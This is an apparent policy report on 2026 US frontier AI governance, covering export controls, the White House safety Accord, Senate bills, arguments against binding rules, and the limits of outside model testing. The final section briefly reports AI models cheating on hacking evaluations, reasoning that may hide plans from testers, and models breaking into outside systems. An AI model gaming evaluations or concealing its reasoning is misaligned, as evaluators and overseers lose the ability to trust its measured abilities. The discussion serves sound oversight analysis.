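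The Commerce Department dropped the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that it did so once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The administration's only legally binding step against a frontier model that summer therefore ended with more promises from the developer.

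### OpenAI agrees to wait

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

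OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government the names of possible customers and received feedback on them. The delay was unnecessary by OpenAI's own standards, because the company said the model had stayed below the critical threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that government access of this kind should not become the "long-term default".

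CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light," saying in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Two weeks earlier, according to another source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

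OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but refusing must have looked risky less than two weeks after Anthropic, a competitor, lost its best models because of a private letter. Still, fear may not have been OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, since it had reportedly begun working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. However, two cases in one month are limited evidence of a regime.

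Still, the critics are right on the practical point that a company has no published criteria to cite and no obvious place to appeal when such a decision goes against it.

### A finished framework that the public could not read

On 3 August the administration announced that it had completed the voluntary testing framework by the June order's deadline. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the administration did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits, and all three reportedly attended a closed White House meeting about the framework on 4 August.

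Officials had good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold, and a hostile state could learn what the NSA worries about. Those reasons apply less to the review procedure. Officials could have disclosed how long a review takes, which agency makes the final decision and what a developer may refuse, without revealing anything about the tests.

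Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for much of this in a letter before the meeting. They wanted to know what standards officials use to judge whether a model is a security risk, which law authorises the export orders, which agencies decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They also argued that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that the low price of Chinese models mattered more, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

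### What the companies signed in September

By September the politics had become harder for the White House. Several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

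Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that companies "should establish" when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
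2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

The word "should" expresses a recommendation. The executives committed to the measures by signing, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that fell short would break no law and could argue about how much it had promised.

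Under the Accord, as under the Illinois law, the developer hires the external auditor, but the Illinois law also protects the auditor's independence and requires a public summary. The Accord is a single page and leaves such terms to the companies. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing it. The auditor measures the company against controls the company chose, so a developer with modest controls could get a good report if they all work.

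Suppose the developer from the first section, with its launch ten days away, had signed the Accord. Its internal team should catch the bypass, and its board committee should make sure engineers fix it. But the four layers set no deadline for the fix and give neither the auditor nor CAISI the power to delay the launch.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the EU's Code of Practice the year before. Unlike them, Meta had not signed the EU code.

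According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks treated the matter as largely finished. The Accord's vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for both views.

Trump's own explanation for such mild terms, that he does not want rules to slow American companies down in a race with China, fits more of what he did than another possible explanation, political donations. In 2025, some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*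 (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The donations surely helped executives get a hearing, but they don't explain the policy very well. Trump cancelled the May order even though OpenAI supported it, and Anthropic, which had spent much of the year in conflict with him, signed the same terms as everyone else in September.

### The deadlines of December

The Accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the right-hand column below adds what each one leaves open.

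| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who will read the report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
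| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Who judges whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, who will check whether the company has complied | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The companies have to announce only the roadmap. Outsiders will be able to check whether it exists, and perhaps whether a company has named an auditor, but will struggle to judge the rest. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having completed any work.

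One advantage of the Accord is its speed. The first audits under the Illinois law are due in 2028, a year after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors under the Accord. Meta, which had offered only its own directors as reviewers in August, would have an outside auditor within five months. If the audits are thorough, the Accord's lack of legal force may matter less for a while.

### The bills in the Senate

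Several senators wanted to bind the companies by law. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models for 45 days, compared with the 30 days the June order allows. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the proposal.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require developers of the most advanced systems to take part, and forbid them to deploy a system if they did not comply. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, while the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

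Another draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would include a power to veto releases. Of the companies' own plans, Anthropic's comes closest to this draft. OpenAI rules out a veto in its plan, and Zuckerberg rejects even fixed reviews in his. A bill with a veto would therefore probably divide the companies, much as the Massachusetts bill did.

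Cruz was also negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 29 September, the day of the Accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated, that the two parties did not yet agree on the text, and that his committee could take up the bill only after the election.

Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome determined opposition. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters of a binding law therefore have to persuade either Trump or enough members to override him. Opponents can succeed by waiting, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will have to start again. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies are due to have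 hired their auditors.

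## Do the arguments against binding rules hold up?

Opponents of a binding law on outside testing give seven main reasons for preferring voluntary agreements. Two are about competition, one among American companies and the other with China, and both can be tested with a simple model of two developers. The other five concern the speed of the technology, differences between state laws, costs for small firms, company secrets, and the government's competence and good faith. Hardly anyone gives all seven. Zuckerberg relies mostly on the race with foreign developers, while OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts bill because it would add another set of state rules. Anthropic wants a binding law but complains about how officials use the powers they already have.

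### A company that waits loses to rivals that do not

Delaying a release for a month of outside testing can be expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.286 billion for the six months to 30 June 2026, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, releasing it 30 days late would cost about $270 million in revenue, and a competitor that launched during the delay might keep some of the customers for good. The harm from an untested model would fall mostly on people outside the company. A chief executive who sincerely wants more testing could therefore decide that the company can't afford to be the only one doing it.

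Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model fully or skip the tests. The table gives invented values for how well each developer does, first with no rule and then with a penalty of 2 for skipping.

| A's choice | B's choice | No rule | Penalty of 2 for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| Tests | Skips | A 1, B 4 | A 1, B 2 |
| Skips | Tests | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
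| Skips | Skips | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

Without a rule, A always does better by skipping the tests. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With the penalty, testing is now the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. If B tests, A gets 3 for testing and 2 for skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 for testing and 0 for skipping. Both companies therefore test, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. Competition at home is thus a reason for a common rule.

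A penalty deters companies only if it is big enough and they expect to be caught. In the table, any penalty above 1 works if the authority catches every violation. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 costs a company 1 on average, which just cancels the gain from skipping. SB 53's $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to lose $270 million by waiting. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be nearly $1 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's rate in early 2026.

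House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The table gives this view some support if the two developers face the same choice again with every new model. Suppose each promises to keep testing as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). It does at least as well by keeping the promise if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before.

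That can fail in two ways. First, each company has to know whether the other really tested, which is difficult without an outsider who checks both. Second, a company that expects the next model or two to decide the whole contest will give very little weight to later rounds. Several people who run these companies talk as if they believe something like this.

In September, the AI companies called for a slowdown after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. This fits the model fairly well, because they asked for everyone to slow down together, as a company would if it preferred 3 to 2 but feared getting 1.

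The invented numbers may overstate the pressure. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, and its revenue still grew rapidly. Banks and hospitals may prefer a well-tested model, so skipping tests would be worth less than 4. If it were worth less than 3, a company could test without losing out to a competitor that didn't, but then a rule requiring tests would do it little harm. The companies can't easily argue both that competition forces them to skip tests and that a rule binding all of them would seriously hurt their ability to compete, unless they mean against a competitor the rule doesn't cover.

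### Rules would hand the lead to China

Many American politicians have such a competitor in mind. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September 2026 and named China as the main threat, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). A country with much better models could have an advantage in cyberattacks, weapons research and intelligence. If American law slowed only American developers, the dangerous abilities would still appear a few months later, in models the United States had less control over.

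This is right if B in the table is a Chinese developer that American law does not reach. B skips the tests, while A runs them to avoid the penalty, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. Without the rule, both would have skipped the tests and got 2. The rule therefore leaves A one point worse off and B two points better off. A law that helps American developers when they compete with one another can hurt them when they compete with a developer it does not cover.

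How much a delay hurts a company depends first on the length of its lead and on what the rule delays. If a developer can train its next model while outsiders test the finished one, the delays from 30-day reviews do not accumulate across models. A company six months ahead would be five months ahead after the first review and still five months ahead after the tenth. A company three weeks ahead would lose its lead. Zuckerberg accepts a version of this in his exception for longer leads. A rule that stopped training would be much more dangerous to a company's lead, which would shrink for as long as the rule lasted.

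It also matters whether the rule applies to the Chinese developer. The EU's AI Act covers foreign models on the European market, and Hassabis's plan would cover those on the American market. Under such a law, B would face the same penalty as A for its American business. B could still skip the tests when supplying customers elsewhere or the Chinese military, and officials would struggle to keep out a model that people can download.

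Chinese developers also face rules at home. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes an extensive Chinese framework for regulating AI risks. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Much of this concerns political content rather than the disasters that American bills address, so the two systems are not equivalent. But the Chinese checks are compulsory, and Chinese developers have come close to the frontier under them.

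American companies seem to choose Chinese models because they are cheap and can be fine-tuned, not because of regulation. The Georgetown researcher Sam Bresnick stressed their low price and told Gioino that companies also want to fine-tune them (train a downloaded model further on their own data). DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are much cheaper. A testing rule would not change that price difference much. Relying on Chinese models is also risky, since Bresnick says there is already talk in China of denying foreigners the most advanced ones.

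The analysis of Trump's argument makes the bolder claim that regulation would slow China too, because Chinese progress is closely tied to American progress. This claim has some merit, because if competitors copy innovations within months, as Zuckerberg argues, faster American releases give Chinese developers more to copy. But the effect could weaken as Chinese developers make more discoveries of their own, and it would be risky to base a law on it.

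Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, thinks the China argument mixes up different kinds of regulation. Nobody would have put off the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because dirty air harms Americans whatever China does. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), he likewise supports an American commission that would protect people from harms at home, such as attacks on their computers. He grants that a badly designed rule could backfire, for instance by reducing the risk of AI-run cyberattacks but also holding back the AI systems that defend against them.

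Matt Reardon, a reader of Sunstein's newsletter, objected that the comparison with pollution misses what people are afraid of. He thinks the debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect against existential risks, and that such rules affect work that might decide a winner-take-all race. A little more pollution does a little more damage, but nobody knows whether a small delay in AI would matter a little or enormously.

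Reardon has a point about limits on development, but it's harder to apply to the rules legislatures have passed, which require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, an annual audit. None of these need delay a release, so the China argument has real force against a long review or a halt to training when the lead is short, but very little against audits.

The argument is also stronger for smaller countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict British rules might deny people AI's benefits without much reducing global risk. The United States, by contrast, can regulate most of the leading developers directly. The study also predicts that the economic gains from AI will come mainly from using it rather than developing it, so a rule for a few developers need not slow the rest of the economy.

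### The technology changes faster than law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit requirement both take effect more than a year and a half after legislators passed them. Developers release several generations of models in that time. European lawmakers had to rework the AI Act partway through to address general-purpose models, and California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Rules can also target the wrong thing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of the RAISE Act as first drafted, points out that developers now rely heavily on filters, monitoring and human oversight outside the model. Testing only the model could miss the safeguards that matter most, or fail to show that they had stopped working.

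These failures are real, but they are a stronger argument against writing detailed instructions into a statute than against a law that sets a general duty and leaves the details to a document that people can update. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank often sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. Under SB 53, a developer can revise its framework when its safeguards change, and must then follow the new version. The EU uses its Code of Practice in a similar way. Rinehart's complaint is just as simple to address, by having the evaluator test the whole system that customers will use.

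A harder problem is that audits go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They suggest that a certificate should name the version and safeguards it covers and lapse when these change significantly. Information security and aviation already use similar systems, but AI experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. A law requiring a review after every change would be unworkable, while annual reviews alone would leave long gaps.

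Voluntary commitments go out of date too. Companies can update them faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but they can also weaken them, and outsiders have little say in it.

People who worry that law adapts too slowly often also worry about powerful officials. The usual remedy for a statute that ages badly is an agency with the discretion to adapt its rules. Anyone who rejects both the statute and the agency is objecting to regulation itself, and should give a reason other than the slowness of legislation.

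### Differing state laws are unworkable

A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If each state could set its own tests, deadlines and definitions, a company might need dozens of slightly different reports about the same model, and lawyers to keep track of them. Spending on this would do very little for safety. One demanding state could also set the rules for the whole country, including for people who have no vote there.

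So far the laws are much more alike than this suggests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the California and New York laws cover the same developers, apart from a few extra conditions in New York, such as an exemption for academic research at accredited universities. In 2026, New York amended its law to require developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, as California does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers may also meet New York's incident-reporting duty by following federal rules.

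Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one. A developer that meets New York's usual deadline for incident reports, for example, will also meet California's longer one.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine approaches: six state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, a set of international voluntary commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current American state law. So the largest difference a global developer faces is between Europe and the United States, and Congress can't remove it by overriding the states.

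The argument for one national rule may get stronger. If the Massachusetts provision passes, companies could comply with both it and the Illinois audit law but might pay twice for some of the same work. Limits on development, such as the limits on AI research in California's SB 27, are the best case for a national rule because they would be harder to reconcile. A company can report to different states in different ways, but it can't train a model more slowly for Californians alone.

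The argument supports a single binding rule that can override weaker or conflicting ones, but it doesn't justify having no binding rule. Congress could also reduce duplication without preempting state laws, by letting a report or audit done for one state count in the others. New York already accepts federal incident reports in this way.

### Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms and open-weight developers

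Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. A start-up must read the same law as Google and may need the same documents, but has far less revenue to pay for them. If these costs are high enough, rules meant to restrain the largest developers could protect them from new competitors.

The clearest figures for general-purpose models are from late 2023, when The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties, the strictest version then under negotiation. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted strict rules, but several of its assumptions push the estimate up. For instance, it assumed San Francisco salaries and five additional employees working for at least three months on each model. It then added the cost of an external evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

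| Computing operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

As critics say, the burden falls hardest on the smallest models. Between the first row and the last, investment grows about 33-fold but the compliance cost less than doubles. Even for the smallest models, though, the compliance cost is a little over 1% of the investment.

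Other estimates are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and models under the EU AI Act, or up to 17% of development costs. Germany's statistical office put the cost for one high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Such costs can be serious for a small company. €400,000 is 20% of the cost of a system that took €2 million to build, but less than 0.1% of the €457 million that The Future Society estimates GPT-4 cost. The high percentages are therefore relevant to small companies that sell AI for hiring or lending, but almost irrelevant to frontier developers.

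Rinehart estimated the work required by the first draft of the RAISE Act by having several language models read it. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The method is weak, and he presents the wide range as a sign of uncertainty. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost about $840,000, less than 1% of the $100 million training cost at which the draft began to apply. The draft also required outside audits, which would presumably add to the cost.

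Official estimates may well be too low. For a Californian rule on risk assessments, AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* compares the official figure of 120 hours with the 400 to 580 hours projected by two language models. If The Future Society's estimates were too low by the same factor, almost five at the top of that range, its shares would rise to between about 0.3% and 6.5%. That would still be small for a frontier model.

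Audits cost more than paperwork, but they are still a small expense for frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that their basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. The most demanding audits, with continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for individual 2026 frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months. A $5 million audit would be less than 0.1% of that six-month spending. The $270 million delay in the earlier example would cost about fifty times as much as the audit, which may explain why companies fight harder over release dates and vetoes than over documents.

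Lawmakers can use size thresholds to exempt small firms. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts roughly five to eight companies above that threshold, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The EU's duties for systemic risk would normally not apply to a model in the first row of the table.

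Any revenue threshold can miss some companies. A new company with billions from investors and no product can train a powerful model without earning $500 million. New York's original threshold, $100 million in training costs, would have covered such a company, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after his veto, describes a good threshold as a compromise between the risk lawmakers care about and what they can measure. A law could close the gap without affecting ordinary start-ups by applying to any company that passes either the revenue or the training-cost threshold.

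Open-weight developers have a separate objection that size thresholds do not resolve. A duty to monitor, repair or switch off a model after people have downloaded it would in effect ban open release, whatever the company's size. SB 1047's shutdown requirement worried people for this reason, although none of the newer state bills in the CSIS comparison includes one. Testing before release does not create this problem, and it is, if anything, more important for a model that nobody can recall. Meta, the leading American supporter of open weights, can certainly afford the tests.

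### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics who see regulatory capture in the 2026 plans suspect that the largest developers want certification because newcomers can't afford it. Zuckerberg similarly warns against entrenching today's leaders. In *Manifesto Destiny*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) agrees about the danger but doubts that Meta will keep its promises to give people more power. He notes that Facebook once let users vote on its policies and later ended the votes.

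There is evidence of capture in the state laws, but the large companies seem to have gained weaker rules more than protection from competition. CSIS finds that the heaviest proposals failed and that modest ones resembling industry practice became law. Anthropic published its own transparency proposal during these debates to influence legislators, and the laws that passed look rather like it. California and New York also dropped audit requirements under industry pressure. But the laws do little to keep competitors out, because they exempt newcomers from the main duties.

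Similar duties could also mean that legislators kept what had proved workable. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company's existing practice is good evidence of what is feasible and also suits the company. Cases in which lawmakers dropped a feasible requirement are more informative. Illinois enacted annual audits less than a year after California removed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so the requirement cannot have been impossible.

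The objection that companies will capture their regulators applies even more strongly to voluntary commitments, where a company can write its own standard, choose the tester and decide what to publish without having to lobby anyone. The risk of capture is a good reason to have someone other than the developers choose evaluators and write tests, to publish lobbying contacts and to keep small firms exempt, but not to leave everything to the largest developers.

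### Outside access endangers trade secrets and model security

A frontier model's weights are a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Auditors may also learn how a company trained its model and then work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues, who want deep audits, acknowledge all of these risks and add that export controls may limit what foreign auditors can see.

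The risk of giving outsiders access depends on what they need. A tester who only sends questions to a model over the internet learns little more than a customer does. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own policy needs emails, meeting notes and test results, which are sensitive but can't be used to run the model. Only some tests require the weights, so the objection to handing them over doesn't apply to most outside checks.

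Companies already share valuable secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict conditions. AI auditors could work on the developer's own premises and equipment, and the Illinois law lets companies require this. Laws can also limit what is published. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California exempts incident reports from its public records laws to protect trade secrets and security.

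The developers' testing agreements with CAISI weaken the argument further, since they would hardly have signed them if every outside test seriously endangered their secrets. A company can refuse a voluntary request that goes too far, but a law might not let it refuse. That is a reason for the law to include a quick way to settle disputes over access and penalties for evaluators who leak.

The security concern is still well founded for the deepest audits, because nobody has yet shown that outsiders can examine the largest models in full without creating new risks. A legislature could reasonably start by requiring documents and controlled testing, and add access to model weights only when it has good evidence that the access is secure.

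### The government lacks the expertise, or would abuse a veto

Officials might approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one because they don't understand it. Officials who do understand it might still use their power to reward friends and punish critics. More staff would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

The evidence on government expertise is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cybersecurity skills found elsewhere in the government. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also fought over who should lead the testing. But UK AISI's tests and OpenAI's own both found that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, so a government body with enough specialists can evidently do useful work on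 frontier models.

A law could give some of the technical work to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that such auditors examine developers while a public body approves the standards and can remove bad auditors, much as the United States has done for company accounts since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The state would still need experts, but fewer than if officials examined developers themselves.

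The worry about abuse has better evidence. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security. It did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since Mythos came first and was somewhat more capable. But the administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and officials published no criteria for comparing the two cases. The June directive against Anthropic also came without a public explanation.

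Officials did all this without a licensing law. In May, after an adviser had suggested a system like the one for new drugs, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But informal power makes it easier to pick them, because there is no common standard to check a decision against.

A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. It could also give the decision to an independent body whose members the president can't dismiss at will, though American courts may not allow that. These limits would have helped Anthropic in June. But a new law would not by itself remove the old powers. If Congress created a careful testing procedure and left export controls unchanged, an administration that failed to restrict a model through the procedure could use export controls instead.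 Congress would therefore have to specify in the statute when officials may still use export controls against a model that has passed its tests.

Even a well-designed veto would carry some risk, because officials who control release dates can hurt a company just by being slow. A legislature that distrusts the current or next administration could start by requiring tests and published results, and give a court the power to block a release.

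### How the arguments rank

The arguments below appear in order of how well the evidence supports them as reasons against binding rules, starting with the best supported. An argument can rank low even if it rests on a true observation.

1. **Government would abuse a veto, or lacks the expertise.** Officials treated companies unevenly in 2026 and gave few public reasons. This is strong evidence against broad discretion and much weaker evidence against mandatory audits. The claim about expertise has less support.
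2. **The technology changes faster than law.** Lawmakers have several times missed what came next, and nobody has settled when a changed model needs a new audit. General duties with details that others can update avoid much of the problem.
3. **Rules would hand the lead to China.** The logic holds when the lead is short and the rule delays releases or stops training. There is little evidence that documents, incident reports or audits would have this effect.
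4. **Outside access endangers secrets.** The risk is serious for model weights, but most checks don't need them, and the companies already admit testers.
5. **Fixed costs hurt small and open-weight developers.** Costs do weigh more on small models, but the known figures are low and the main state duties exempt small firms. Open-weight developers have a good case against duties they can't carry out after release.
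6. **Differing state laws are unworkable.** The laws in force or about to take effect are nearly the same. New limits on development could change this, and the remedy would be a federal rule.
7. **A company that waits loses to its rivals.** The pressure is probably real, and the companies' own calls for a joint slowdown fit it. As an argument against a rule that binds all of them it comes last, because such a rule is what would relieve the pressure.

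## What can an outside tester do when the company sets the terms?

Most leading developers already let outsiders test their models, usually under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers have a lot of influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The tests have found real flaws, but what a result means depends on those terms.

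### The steps of an invited test

Before an invited test begins, the company and the tester agree on what it will cover. If it covers only hacking, the tester can say nothing about biological weapons, and readers may wrongly assume that the model poses no such risk. The two also have to agree on whether the tester may reveal that the test took place. If a developer can keep unfavourable tests secret, five published reports of safe models mean little, because outsiders can't tell whether testers examined five models or fifteen.

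The developer then supplies a model, which may differ from the one customers will get. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to the institute's list of its work. A snapshot is a saved version of a model, which the developer may keep training or give different filters before release. The test result applies to the public model only if nothing important has changed, and the tester can't know that without checking the released version.

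Testing only the models that a company plans to release also misses the ones its own staff use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot, a year later, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

How much a tester can conclude depends most of all on the level of access.

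| What the developer supplies | What the tester can establish | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | What a customer can get the product to do | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do once someone gets past its protections | How hard the real protections are to get past |
| The model's internal reasoning | Whether the reasoning mentions the test, or a plan that the answer leaves out | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
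| The weights | How the model behaves after retraining or changes to its inner workings | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
| Staff and documents | How the company trained the model and who approved its release | Whether anything is missing from the records |

Developers frequently provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. An ordinary customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard is blocking it. Testing without safeguards resolves this but measures only ability, so a tester who wants to judge the product also needs the public version.

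Testers also need a full record of what the model did. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill, so a tester who sees only the scores would overestimate the model's ability.

Outside testers also have limited time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its evaluations and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same month, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. The 30-day windows in Hassabis's plan and Trump's June order would be much longer than a few days.

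A short test can prove that a flaw exists, but finding nothing is poor evidence that there is none. Suppose testers need six hours on average to find a way past a model's safeguards, with the same chance of success in every hour. Two people working for a week (80 hours in total) will almost certainly find one. But safeguards are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for some kinds of request. If the average rises 40-fold, to 240 hours, the two testers have a 72% chance of finding nothing in a week (e^(−80/240) ≈ 0.72) and a 37% chance of finding nothing in three weeks. A clean result from a one-week test is therefore weaker evidence that no flaw exists for a well-protected model than for a poorly protected one.

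Outside testers need enough computing power as well as enough time. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured ability. A tester with too little computing power could report that a model fails at a task that a well-funded attacker could get it to do.

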